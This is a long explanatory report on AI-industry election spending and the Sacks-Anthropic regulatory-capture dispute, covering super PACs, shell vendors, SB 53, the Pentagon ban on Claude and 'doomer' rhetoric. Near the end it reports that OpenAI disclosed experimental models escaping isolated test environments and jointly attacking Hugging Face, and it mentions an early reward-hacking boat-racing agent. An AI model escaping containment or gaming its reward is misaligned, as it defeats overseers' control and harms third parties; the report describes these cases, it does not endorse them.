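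Under this arrangement, Democratic primary voters and Republican voters each see ads from a group of their own party, while the same few people pay for both groups. By October 2025 the new fund had irked the White House, according to an NBC News report that the Campaign Legal Center (2026), an election-money watchdog, cites in a complaint against the two arms. The White House may have been irritated because the network helped Democrats, since the network agreed with Sacks on nearly all policy.

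By the end of January 2026 the network had entered only two congressional races, following Fairshake's method of punishing opponents and rewarding allies. In New York it opposed Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act. In Texas it supported Chris Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk, who was running for an open seat and promised investment in AI infrastructure.

### Build American AI

The network also includes a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. It can run "issue ads" that mention candidates and comment on their records on AI. According to NOTUS, if these ads avoid phrases like "vote for" or "defeat", the group generally has to report only its total income to the tax authorities once a year. But it must report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) any broadcast ads that name a candidate shortly before an election.

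Nathan Leamer, who directs Build American AI, has argued that the best way to win people over is to tell them how AI could revive American manufacturing or produce tools that help consumers. But WIRED (2026) found that the group was also paying social media influencers to promote the American AI industry and warn about China. The sample text they were offered included "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" and a warning that a Chinese victory could take Americans' jobs and expose their children's personal data.

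WIRED learned of the campaign when SM4, the firm recruiting influencers, invited the article's author to take part. Several other creators then confirmed that they had received similar offers. Influencers do not always disclose who pays them, so viewers may mistake a paid video for the influencer's own unprompted opinion. Political ads on television do name the group behind them, though viewers may not recognize the name.

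Build American AI's total spending is unknown, but Leading the Future's filings show the most it could have received from that super PAC. Leading the Future had spent $24.4 million by the end of March 2026, including $20 million that went to its two party arms, so it could have given the nonprofit at most about $4 million. If Build American AI had a much larger budget than that, most of the money came from donors who gave to it directly and whom the public cannot identify.

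### Pledges, gifts and cash in hand

Almost all of Leading the Future's disclosed money came from four people. The table combines the filings that NOTUS, Transformer and the Campaign Legal Center examined, and covers gifts reported through March 2026.

| Donor | Recipient | 2025 | Early 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $12.5m | $12.5m | $25m |
| Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $12.5m | $12.5m | $25m |
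| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5m | none | $12.5m |
| Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5m | none | $12.5m |
| Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 | none | $500,000 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 | none | $250,000 |
| Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 | none | $100,000 |

Press reports give much larger sums, partly because they mix up what donors promised, what donors paid and what the network had left. In January 2026 the network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million. On the same day, Leading the Future filed a report showing that it had raised $50.3 million. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the combined cash of the super PACs at $49.6 million.

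Money held by Build American AI could account for some of the difference, since it appears in no FEC filing. Pledges that had not yet been paid could account for much of the rest. Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman had each pledged $50 million at the launch, according to PYMNTS, which reported the money as already in place. Andreessen and Horowitz paid the second half of their pledge in early 2026, while the Brockmans stopped at $25 million.

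Another $125 million total has a different origin. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and $50 million from their firm, which comes to $125 million with the Brockmans' gifts. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, gives the same total. Both appear to count the same $50 million twice, once under the firm's name and once under the founders' names. Leading the Future's cash balance supports the lower total of $75.5 million in Transformer's table, because at the end of March the group had spent $24.4 million and had $51.1 million left. If it had received $125 million, it would have had about $100 million left.

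| Date | Raised, according to the network | Raised, in Leading the Future's own filings | Cash in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $100m at launch | nothing filed yet | not reported |
| End of 2025 | $125m | $50.3m | $39.3m, or $49.6m with the party arms |
| End of March 2026 | over $140m | $75.5m | $51.1m |
| End of June 2026 | not stated | not stated | $31.5m |
| Late October 2026 | not stated | not stated | $34m across the network |
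| After the election | not stated | not stated | just over $20m |

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) is the source for the $140 million announced in spring, and its *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) is the source for the June balance. Between the two reports, Leading the Future's cash fell by about $20 million, the same amount it sent to its party arms, so it probably took in little new money that spring.

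Spending figures can also count the same money twice. When Leading the Future sends $5 million to Think Big, the money counts as a disbursement, and it counts again when Think Big buys ads with it. By late October Leading the Future had disbursed about $52 million, but $40 million of that was transfers to the two party arms. Many published totals also cover more than this network. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, but that figure includes Public First, the rival network that Anthropic backs. White's total of $250 million includes the crypto industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a total of more than $180 million, which includes Anthropic's gifts and money for nonprofits.

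### Meta's state committees

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, built its own operation for state elections with company money. By February 2026 it had committed $65 million. The money went first to two committees launched in 2025, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California and, for other states, the American Technology Excellence Project. Meta was also spending outside California, although AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) describes the effort as mainly Californian.

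Meta's national committee, like Leading the Future, drew its leaders from both parties. Quartz (2025) reported that Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm, would lead it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve his relations with Republicans. In early 2026 Meta added a committee for each party, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. The first targets were in Texas and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*. Meta supported Republican candidates in Texas, where it was building three AI data centres, and entered at least four state legislative races in Illinois.

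Here too, the headline sum is a budget, not the amount spent. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*, a record of one committee's finances, lists $2.8 million in contributions and $1.4 million in spending. But state campaigns are cheap enough that a few hundred thousand dollars, which would make little difference in a Senate race, can pay for most of the advertising voters see in a state house race. State legislatures had also passed nearly all the AI laws that Meta objected to.

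Meta said it wanted to elect state candidates who "embrace AI development" and would defend American technology at home and abroad. In a statement quoted by Quartz, Baker called for legislators who would not let the country's technological future pass to "global adversaries". Meta sells advertising and builds data centres, so it has many reasons besides AI safety rules to want allies in state government. Meta's spending is therefore weaker evidence of a campaign against safety advocates than that of Leading the Future, whose first target was the co-author of a frontier AI law.

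### Why the ads seldom mentioned AI

Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns from the AI-funded super PACs. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission called Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future financed both ads, and neither mentioned AI. Public First's super PACs also adjusted their message about Trump to suit the voters they wanted to reach. An ad from one of the AI super PAC networks, quoted by ArcaMax, praised the Oregon Democrat Val Hoyle for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs.

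Super PACs want their candidates to win, and few voters choose a member of Congress based on the candidate's views on AI regulation. Consultants therefore use whatever message works in a given district, which in a party primary is often about loyalty or hostility to Trump. Crypto's super PACs did the same in 2024.

AI was also unpopular. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. An ad praising a candidate for keeping AI rules light might well have lost that candidate votes. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, told NOTUS that the industry could not "just hope to co-opt a complacent public". He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the content of the ads suggests that Leading the Future's consultants viewed voters similarly.

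Politicians learned what the donors wanted by reading the news and the filings. A legislator thinking of sponsoring a safety bill could see who had paid for the attacks on Bores. The network could therefore warn politicians against sponsoring such bills while talking to voters about other issues. It left the public argument for AI mostly to Build American AI.

The practice is legal, and unions and business groups have long done much the same, but it makes election results harder to interpret. A win or loss after ads about MAGA does not show that voters want AI laws blocked or that they reject AI safety. To find out who was behind the ad for McAdams, a voter would have had to look up Think Big's donors, find Leading the Future among them, and then look up that group's donors.

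### The Delaware companies

On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that American Mission and Think Big were hiding the firms they paid. Think Big had spent about $6.7 million, 96.8 percent of it through Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had spent about $4.4 million, 94.4 percent of it through Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no website. Lantern's only identifiable client was Think Big, while Summit Ridge's were American Mission and its Florida namesake.

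The two super PACs reported paying these companies for many services, including polling, television and digital ads, direct mail, text messages and even banking fees. The Campaign Legal Center finds it implausible that a new company with one or two clients did all this itself. It thinks established firms did the work and the Delaware companies only passed on the money.

Federal law requires a super PAC to name anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but the PAC does not usually have to name its vendors' subcontractors. The FEC accepted this in a 1983 opinion for Walter Mondale's presidential campaign because the vendor was separate from the campaign, negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The complaint argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail this test.

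The complaint against the AI super PACs cites older cases in which the commission acted. In one, Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate, paid for automated phone calls through his media firm to keep a company connected to the white supremacist David Duke out of his reports. Jenkins admitted his purpose. The complaint contains no such admission, and the public record does not show who owns or works for the two companies. The matching dates and addresses make common control likely, but they are circumstantial evidence.

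The legal outcome is uncertain too. In 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against the committee that had run Trump's 2020 campaign. They thought a committee must name a subcontractor only when the first recipient merely passes the money on. The Campaign Legal Center disagrees and has challenged the dismissal in court. If the commissioners' view prevails, the super PACs could defend themselves by showing that Lantern and Summit Ridge did some real work, such as planning campaigns or buying airtime.

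The sums grew after the complaint, and by late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

The arrangement conceals the consultants and advertising firms, but not the donors, whose names are in the filings. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that those firms may not have wanted the public to know they worked against AI regulation. Most political consultants also work for only one party, and their clients might object to their working for a network that helps the other. Outsiders can hardly check whether a super PAC coordinated illegally with a candidate through a shared consultant if they do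 not know whom the super PAC hired.

### The donors' defence and OpenAI's distance

Andreessen Horowitz defended its spending as being in the national interest. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, wrote that with the wrong policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", along with the country's economic strength and security. Vlasto and Moffatt presented the network as a "counterforce" to opponents who were already organised. They described these opponents as "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down, keep American workers from its benefits and create a patchwork of state rules.

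This was partly true. By 2025 safety advocates had years of philanthropic money behind them and had got serious bills through two large state legislatures. But they had no AI election fund close to the size of Leading the Future, so in campaign finance the counterforce was Public First, which started months later. Leading the Future's donors also stood to gain, since Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many AI companies and lighter rules could raise their value. That is a reason to examine the firm's arguments closely, but it does not make the case for uniform national rules wrong.

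Brockman's gifts were awkward for OpenAI because he was its president, the company had supported the moratorium on state laws, and many reporters called Leading the Future an OpenAI super PAC. OpenAI staff complained that the company's leaders were trying to block regulation. Inc. (2026) reported that at a meeting in May 2026, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future.

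OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, said that the company had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, that Brockman and his wife had acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor knew the details of its operations. It added, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI." It also told groups working on AI policy to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing, meaning paid campaigns made to look like spontaneous public support. Build American AI's influencer campaign, which WIRED had exposed a month earlier, fits that description well, although OpenAI did not name it.

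The filings support the central claim, since they do not list OpenAI as a donor. In practice, the company is less separate from its president's political spending, because he has far more say over its policy than an ordinary employee who gives to a campaign. He and his wife spent $25 million on AI policy, and politicians could reasonably assume that he would bring the same views to work.

Ten days later Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had caused and that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time". The message became public only in September, through a New York Times report described in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future had told the Times in February that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that some OpenAI employees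 were donating to, attributed the couple's decision to pressure from inside and outside the company. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

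## The charge that Anthropic sought regulatory capture

Anthropic was the only major AI company to back California's SB 53 before it passed, and it had opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, accused the company of supporting regulation to hurt its competitors.

### The exchange of October 2025

The quarrel began with a talk in Berkeley by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Clark (2025) published the text on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but with AI, Clark argued, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He added that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public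 otherwise.

Clark expected the technology to go further than almost anyone thought, and wrote that he was "deeply afraid". Anthropic's newest model sometimes seemed to act as though it knew it was a tool, and AI systems had begun to write parts of the code used to build their successors. He wanted the public to force companies to share data on jobs and on users' mental health, and to publish details about misaligned systems. He named no bill in the essay. A suspicious reader could point to one passage, in which Clark wrote that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" and that policy ideas should be ready when it comes.

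Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had backed SB 53 only because Congress was slow. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and hoped that modest rules now would prevent the kind of restrictive reaction that followed accidents in the nuclear industry.

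The argument soon moved from competition to Anthropic's relationship with the White House. When a Bloomberg columnist wrote that Anthropic's principles had made it a White House target, Sacks replied that the company had chosen to present itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration", according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). He denied targeting Anthropic and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use.

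On 20 October Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he disclosed an investment in the company by his venture capital firm, Greylock. Sacks responded by attacking Hoffman's political spending. He then wrote, in a post quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, that the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulations through Democratic states. This accusation is different from regulatory capture, and it fits SB 53 poorly because the law does not regulate the political slant of models.

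Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered both accusations on 21 October without naming Sacks. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) listed the company's government contracts, its praise for Trump's AI plan and its preference for a single federal standard. It also cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that found an earlier Claude model less politically biased than most competitors. On regulatory capture, Amodei argued that SB 53 exempted smaller companies and that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups, since tens of thousands were its customers.

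### What economists mean by capture

The charge draws on a theory from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that companies often prefer rules that keep newcomers out over cash subsidies, because subsidies attract newcomers who then want a share. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also noted that Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

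Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" and finds his evidence weak. He showed that states with longer rail hauls tended to allow heavier trucks, and inferred that railways there had less reason to fight them. But those states may have had fewer people, which would make heavy trucks less dangerous. Stigler also largely ignored the possibility that a rule that benefits a company may benefit the public too.

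New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes a stricter definition from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, under which capture means that regulation is repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". By this definition, a company that gains from a law is not guilty of capture unless it also intended and caused the harm to the public.

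The AI industry as a whole did not acquire SB 53, since its trade groups fought the bill. Sacks was accusing one company of using the law against the rest of the industry. For that to be true:

1. The rules Anthropic supported must cost companies money.
2. The costs must fall harder on its rivals than on Anthropic.
3. Anthropic must have supported the rules for that reason.
4. Its influence must have produced the state bills.

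### What SB 53 costs, and who pays

To comply with SB 53, a large developer must pay staff to write a safety framework, assess each model, report incidents and run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. These costs are small compared with the cost of building frontier models, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues about this kind of regulation in general. If compliance took twenty full-time employees at $500,000 each, the company would spend $10 million a year, or 2 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which the main duties begin. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53's "measure of legislative restraint", according to AI News.

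The claim that the costs fall harder on rivals is wrong about the startups Sacks said he was defending. Startups that build on someone else's model generally have no duties under SB 53, and small companies that train a frontier model are exempt from the main ones. Such exemptions are common. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by the experts Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047, compares them to banking rules that apply the closest scrutiny only to banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

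Anthropic was well above the threshold. Amodei put its annual revenue, projected from recent sales, at $7 billion. He also said that Anthropic had supported the exemption and proposed an early version of it. A company that wanted to hold back newcomers would have asked for a lower threshold or no exemption. And if every large company spends roughly the same amount on compliance, it burdens Anthropic more than Google, whose parent takes in more than $300 billion a year.

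Stigler's theory can explain the exemption without supporting Sacks's charge. Stigler observed that small firms often do better in politics than in the market, because legislators take into account how many of them there are. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. California's legislators likewise had good political reasons to exempt startups, regardless of what Anthropic wanted.

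### The evidence on motive

Sacks's post relied on Clark's essay, which is weak evidence that Anthropic was faking its fears. In December 2016, when Clark and Amodei both worked at OpenAI, they were already writing about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. They described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by steering its boat in circles and repeatedly catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Anthropic was founded four years later, so they had no company of their own to protect from competition.

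People who sincerely support a policy can also notice that it helps their business. Anthropic spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times the previous quarter's total, according to Politico figures cited in Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. 404 Media noted that many of the industry's critics would agree with Sacks that frightening talk about AI is self-serving, since it makes the companies that build AI look powerful and valuable. That benefit may explain why an AI company would publish an essay like Clark's, but it doesn't explain why the company would want to be regulated.

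Some of Anthropic's evidence that it acts on principle is also ambiguous. Amodei said the company had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell its services to Chinese-controlled firms. He also wanted tighter limits on advanced chip sales to China, and those limits would hold back Chinese laboratories that compete with Anthropic.

Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is better evidence. The company asked for amendments that would reduce the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and after Wiener accepted many of them, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Gizmodo oversimplifies this when it says Anthropic opposed the bill. Anthropic would hardly have argued for a lighter bill if it had wanted the heaviest possible burden on the industry. Its record is consistent with wanting some regulation, but also wanting that regulation to be easy to comply with.

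The free-market R Street Institute uses a theory that allows for both sincere and self-interested motives. "Bootleggers and Baptists" is an economist's account of bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers support because the bans bring them customers. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Anthropic could be both at once, and in that case evidence about its sincerity would not settle whether the law is good, and the law's text would be a better guide.

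### Who produced the state bills

Anthropic did not start the push for SB 53. Wiener had been working on frontier AI legislation since early 2024, and Newsom's expert group published its recommendations in June 2025. On 9 July, Wiener announced amendments based on those recommendations. The bill's co-sponsors at that point were Encode AI, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project (Encode AI, 2025), all advocacy groups. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, in the last weeks of the session.

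Anthropic helped to shape the exemption, but companies that opposed the bill had at least as much effect on the final text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes made "to address opposition concerns" after the committee had approved an earlier version by 10 votes to none. These included removing audits, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

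The "state regulatory frenzy" was mostly about subjects other than AI safety. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,102 bills related to AI in that year's sessions. Only a dozen, in nine states, were AI safety bills like SB 53. Another 33 were broad consumer protection bills like Colorado's, and 320 dealt with deepfakes. SB 53 mattered far more than a typical deepfake bill, which a count of bills doesn't show. But Anthropic cannot have been principally responsible for the wave of legislation when AI safety, its own cause, accounted for only about one bill in ninety.

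Sacks could have put more emphasis on Anthropic's lobbying against the moratorium, which would have blocked most of these laws. But many others also opposed the moratorium, including state officials from both parties. Anthropic's donations to Public First came after SB 53 had become law.

### A better case against Anthropic

Although SB 53 costs startups almost nothing, a critic can still argue that it favours Anthropic. Amodei told KQED that the testing and disclosure the bill required were "something that Anthropic actually already does", so the company gave up little by endorsing it. A competitor that had planned to spend less on safety would now have to catch up or risk a fine. Wiener's office presented this as a virtue, saying in a California State Senate press release that the bill turned the laboratories' voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field".

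Safety framework requirements may indirectly discourage open-weight releases. An open-weight developer large enough to need a framework must publicly describe how it reduces risks that it can no longer control once it releases the weights. Its lawyers may worry that the document will be used against it after an accident, and advise it to keep the next model closed. Startups that would have run the free model might then pay for Claude instead. Amodei's point that startups are Anthropic's customers does not answer this, because a company that sells models to startups has reason to want many startups but few other suppliers.

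A light law can also lead to a stricter one. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year whether the definitions of covered models and developers should change, and the legislature could lower the revenue threshold. Officials who revise the rules will need technical advice, and they will often get it from the companies they regulate, even if no one is corrupt or acting in bad faith. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that fast innovation, a gap in knowledge between companies and regulators, and the concentration of resources make AI especially prone to regulatory capture.

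Useful safety rules have favoured large companies before. The economist Sam Peltzman, discussed by Conversable Economist (2022), gives the example of drug trials, which established manufacturers can afford more easily than small innovators. He also notes that the 2010 banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the business.

This version of the charge plausibly describes Anthropic's interests, but there is little evidence of harm. Meta, then the leading American developer of open-weight models, called SB 53 a step in the right direction, according to Gizmodo. Smaller open-weight developers fall under the exemption. The final text also excludes risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form, which removes one common worry about open models. The competitor must now catch up, but any safety rule puts pressure on companies that would otherwise do less. To show capture in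 Carpenter and Moss's sense, a critic would have to show that SB 53 made the public worse off, and Sacks did not try to do so. Future amendments could change this assessment, particularly if Anthropic lobbied to bring smaller or open-weight developers under the main duties.

### The accusers' own interests

The donors to Leading the Future also stood to gain from the policy they wanted, and by the end of 2025 they had given about $50 million to support it.

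Regulatory capture can mean less regulation as well as more. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts, who worried mainly about industry influence leading to weak rules or none. Fifteen named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues officials consider, as a way companies get what they want. These are opinions and do not prove that any particular campaign succeeded. Andreessen Horowitz can claim, as Anthropic does, that its interests happen to coincide with the country's, and both claims deserve the same scrutiny.

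Sacks had his own financial ties to the AI industry. His firm, Craft Ventures, had owned part of xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic. Gizmodo reports that in July 2025 the firm led or joined a $22 million funding round for Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors. Vultron's announcement described Craft as "co-founded by White House AI adviser David Sacks". In September Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked whether he had exceeded the 130 days a year that his part-time government post allowed.

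Sacks and Craft said that they had sold large parts of their AI and cryptocurrency investments. Such sales reduce a conflict of interest but do not remove it if the firm keeps investing in companies that sell to the government's suppliers. Sacks's investments do not make his argument about Anthropic wrong, just as Hoffman's stake did not make his defence of the company wrong. But Sacks's post offered little beyond his word about Anthropic's motives, and his investments are a reason to give that word little weight.

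### The government and Anthropic after the quarrel

The administration had willingly done business with Anthropic before October. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to develop AI for national security. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced a deal to offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025).

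There was also friction between Anthropic and the White House before Clark published his essay. Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and had publicly opposed the moratorium. He was absent from a White House dinner for technology executives in early September. Anthropic had also refused to let federal law enforcement agencies use Claude for some purposes, including domestic surveillance, according to a Semafor report described in Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*.

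The serious break came in February 2026, over military use. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either and would act within the law, but it insisted on unrestricted access, TribLive reported. On 26 February Amodei said the company could not agree "in good conscience". Anthropic argued that legal language in the Pentagon's proposed compromise would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards "at will", according to PBS.

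The next day Trump called the company "Leftwing nut jobs" and ordered agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon got six months to phase it out. It also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred the company from future military contracts and restricted contractors' use of its systems. Anthropic said it would challenge the designation in court, according to Tech Brew's *Trump gives the Claude shoulder* (2026). The General Services Administration ended the $1 deal, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). FedScoop reported that the State Department and the health department also moved to drop Claude.

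Observers disagreed about how much this would hurt Anthropic. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the lost contract mattered less than the pressure on Amazon, Google, Palantir and other companies that worked with both Anthropic and the government. Legal experts cited by Tech Brew thought the designation probably applied only to military work.

The dispute is some evidence about Anthropic's motives, because the company gave up a large contract and risked much more over limits that brought it no obvious commercial advantage. But those limits concerned surveillance and weapons, so the dispute does not show why Anthropic supported SB 53.

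The order of events does not show that the October quarrel caused the ban. The stated disagreement was about contract terms, and Anthropic's objection to domestic surveillance predated the quarrel. However, Sacks's posts about "Woke AI" and a "foe of the Trump administration" belong to the same line of attack as Trump's "Leftwing" remark in February. A former Trump official quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* took the same line, complaining about political donations by Anthropic and its backers, the company's ties to effective altruism, and Amodei's insult.

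OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and Sam Altman said that the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If the terms were that close, hostility towards Anthropic would help explain why it was banned while OpenAI got a contract. But the wording may have differed in ways that mattered to the Pentagon, and Anthropic had already fought over it in public. The quarrel probably made a compromise harder, but no public evidence shows that it decided the outcome.

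Seven months later the administration was again making agreements with Anthropic. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. A year earlier, California's legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53 to satisfy the bill's opponents.

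## The claim that fear of AI was manufactured by doomers

Besides questioning Anthropic's motives, Sacks claimed that Americans distrusted AI because rich donors had paid to frighten them. He first made this claim in June 2025, four months before he attacked Anthropic, and repeated it in stronger terms that November. By September 2026, President Trump was calling the fear of AI a hoax.

### How officials used the word

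"Doomer" began as internet slang for people who expected oil shortages or climate change to make society collapse. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview about Silicon Valley's culture, calls it the Valley's lowest-status label, for the sort of pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. An engineer with doubts about AI may keep quiet to avoid being called one.

Sacks applied the claim to much more than fear of extinction. When Barack Obama shared a warning about job losses from AI in June 2025, Sacks told Republicans on X that it was "part of an influence operation" to bring about "Global AI Governance". He said the organisers were effective altruist billionaires who had long funded left-wing causes, and called their campaign the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". The phrase echoes President Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex" and implies that people make a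 living from the fear. Sacks also said it was fine to be concerned about such a powerful technology.

Many people who worry about their jobs find talk of extinction silly. Sacks treated both worries as products of a single campaign, which let him answer a popular concern by attacking an unpopular group. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, interprets the later attacks on effective altruism as an attempt to discredit public anxiety before it led to legislation. That is an inference about motive, but it fits how widely officials applied the label. In January 2026, Sacks added a patriotic argument, warning that pessimism could cause the United States to lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026).

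### Predictions that had not come true

Sacks made a more serious argument in a long post in August 2025, which said, "The Doomer narratives were wrong" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). He wrote that doomers had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave every competitor behind, but the top models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and five American companies kept overtaking one another. He also argued that open-source models offered 80 to 90 percent of the capability at 10 to 20 percent of the cost, which made it harder for any one company to dominate. He said people still had to prompt the models heavily and check their output, and the models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. He called predictions of catastrophic job losses as overhyped as AGI itself.

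He had a point. Some prominent safety writers had described a sudden takeoff by a single system, and nothing like it had happened. The 2023 open letter had asked for a pause on anything more powerful than GPT-4, and companies had since released many such models without a catastrophe. Campaigners who issue urgent warnings for years without stating what would prove them wrong give outsiders a reason to stop listening. Trump made the argument more bluntly on 21 September 2026, when he mocked people who had predicted that "We'll all be dead", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

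Advocates reply that their worst fears concern systems more capable than those of 2025, and that a serious risk can go years without causing a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 percent a year, there would be a 97 percent chance of getting through three years without one. They also draw the opposite conclusion from competition, arguing that closely matched companies have a reason to cut their safety tests short and that having five similar models does not make any of them controllable.

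A later incident is hard to reconcile with part of Sacks's assessment, his view that AI models are tools that need a person at every stage. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its experimental models had escaped from isolated test environments, got online and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site that stores code (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). The incident fell far short of what doomers describe, and it does not show that the models chose their own ultimate goals.

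### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks shifted his argument from whether fears of AI were true to where they came from. In the post that popularised the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", he relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who had mapped AI safety funding and traced more than $1 billion to a few donors. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm. He concluded that "propaganda money" had reshaped the American debate.

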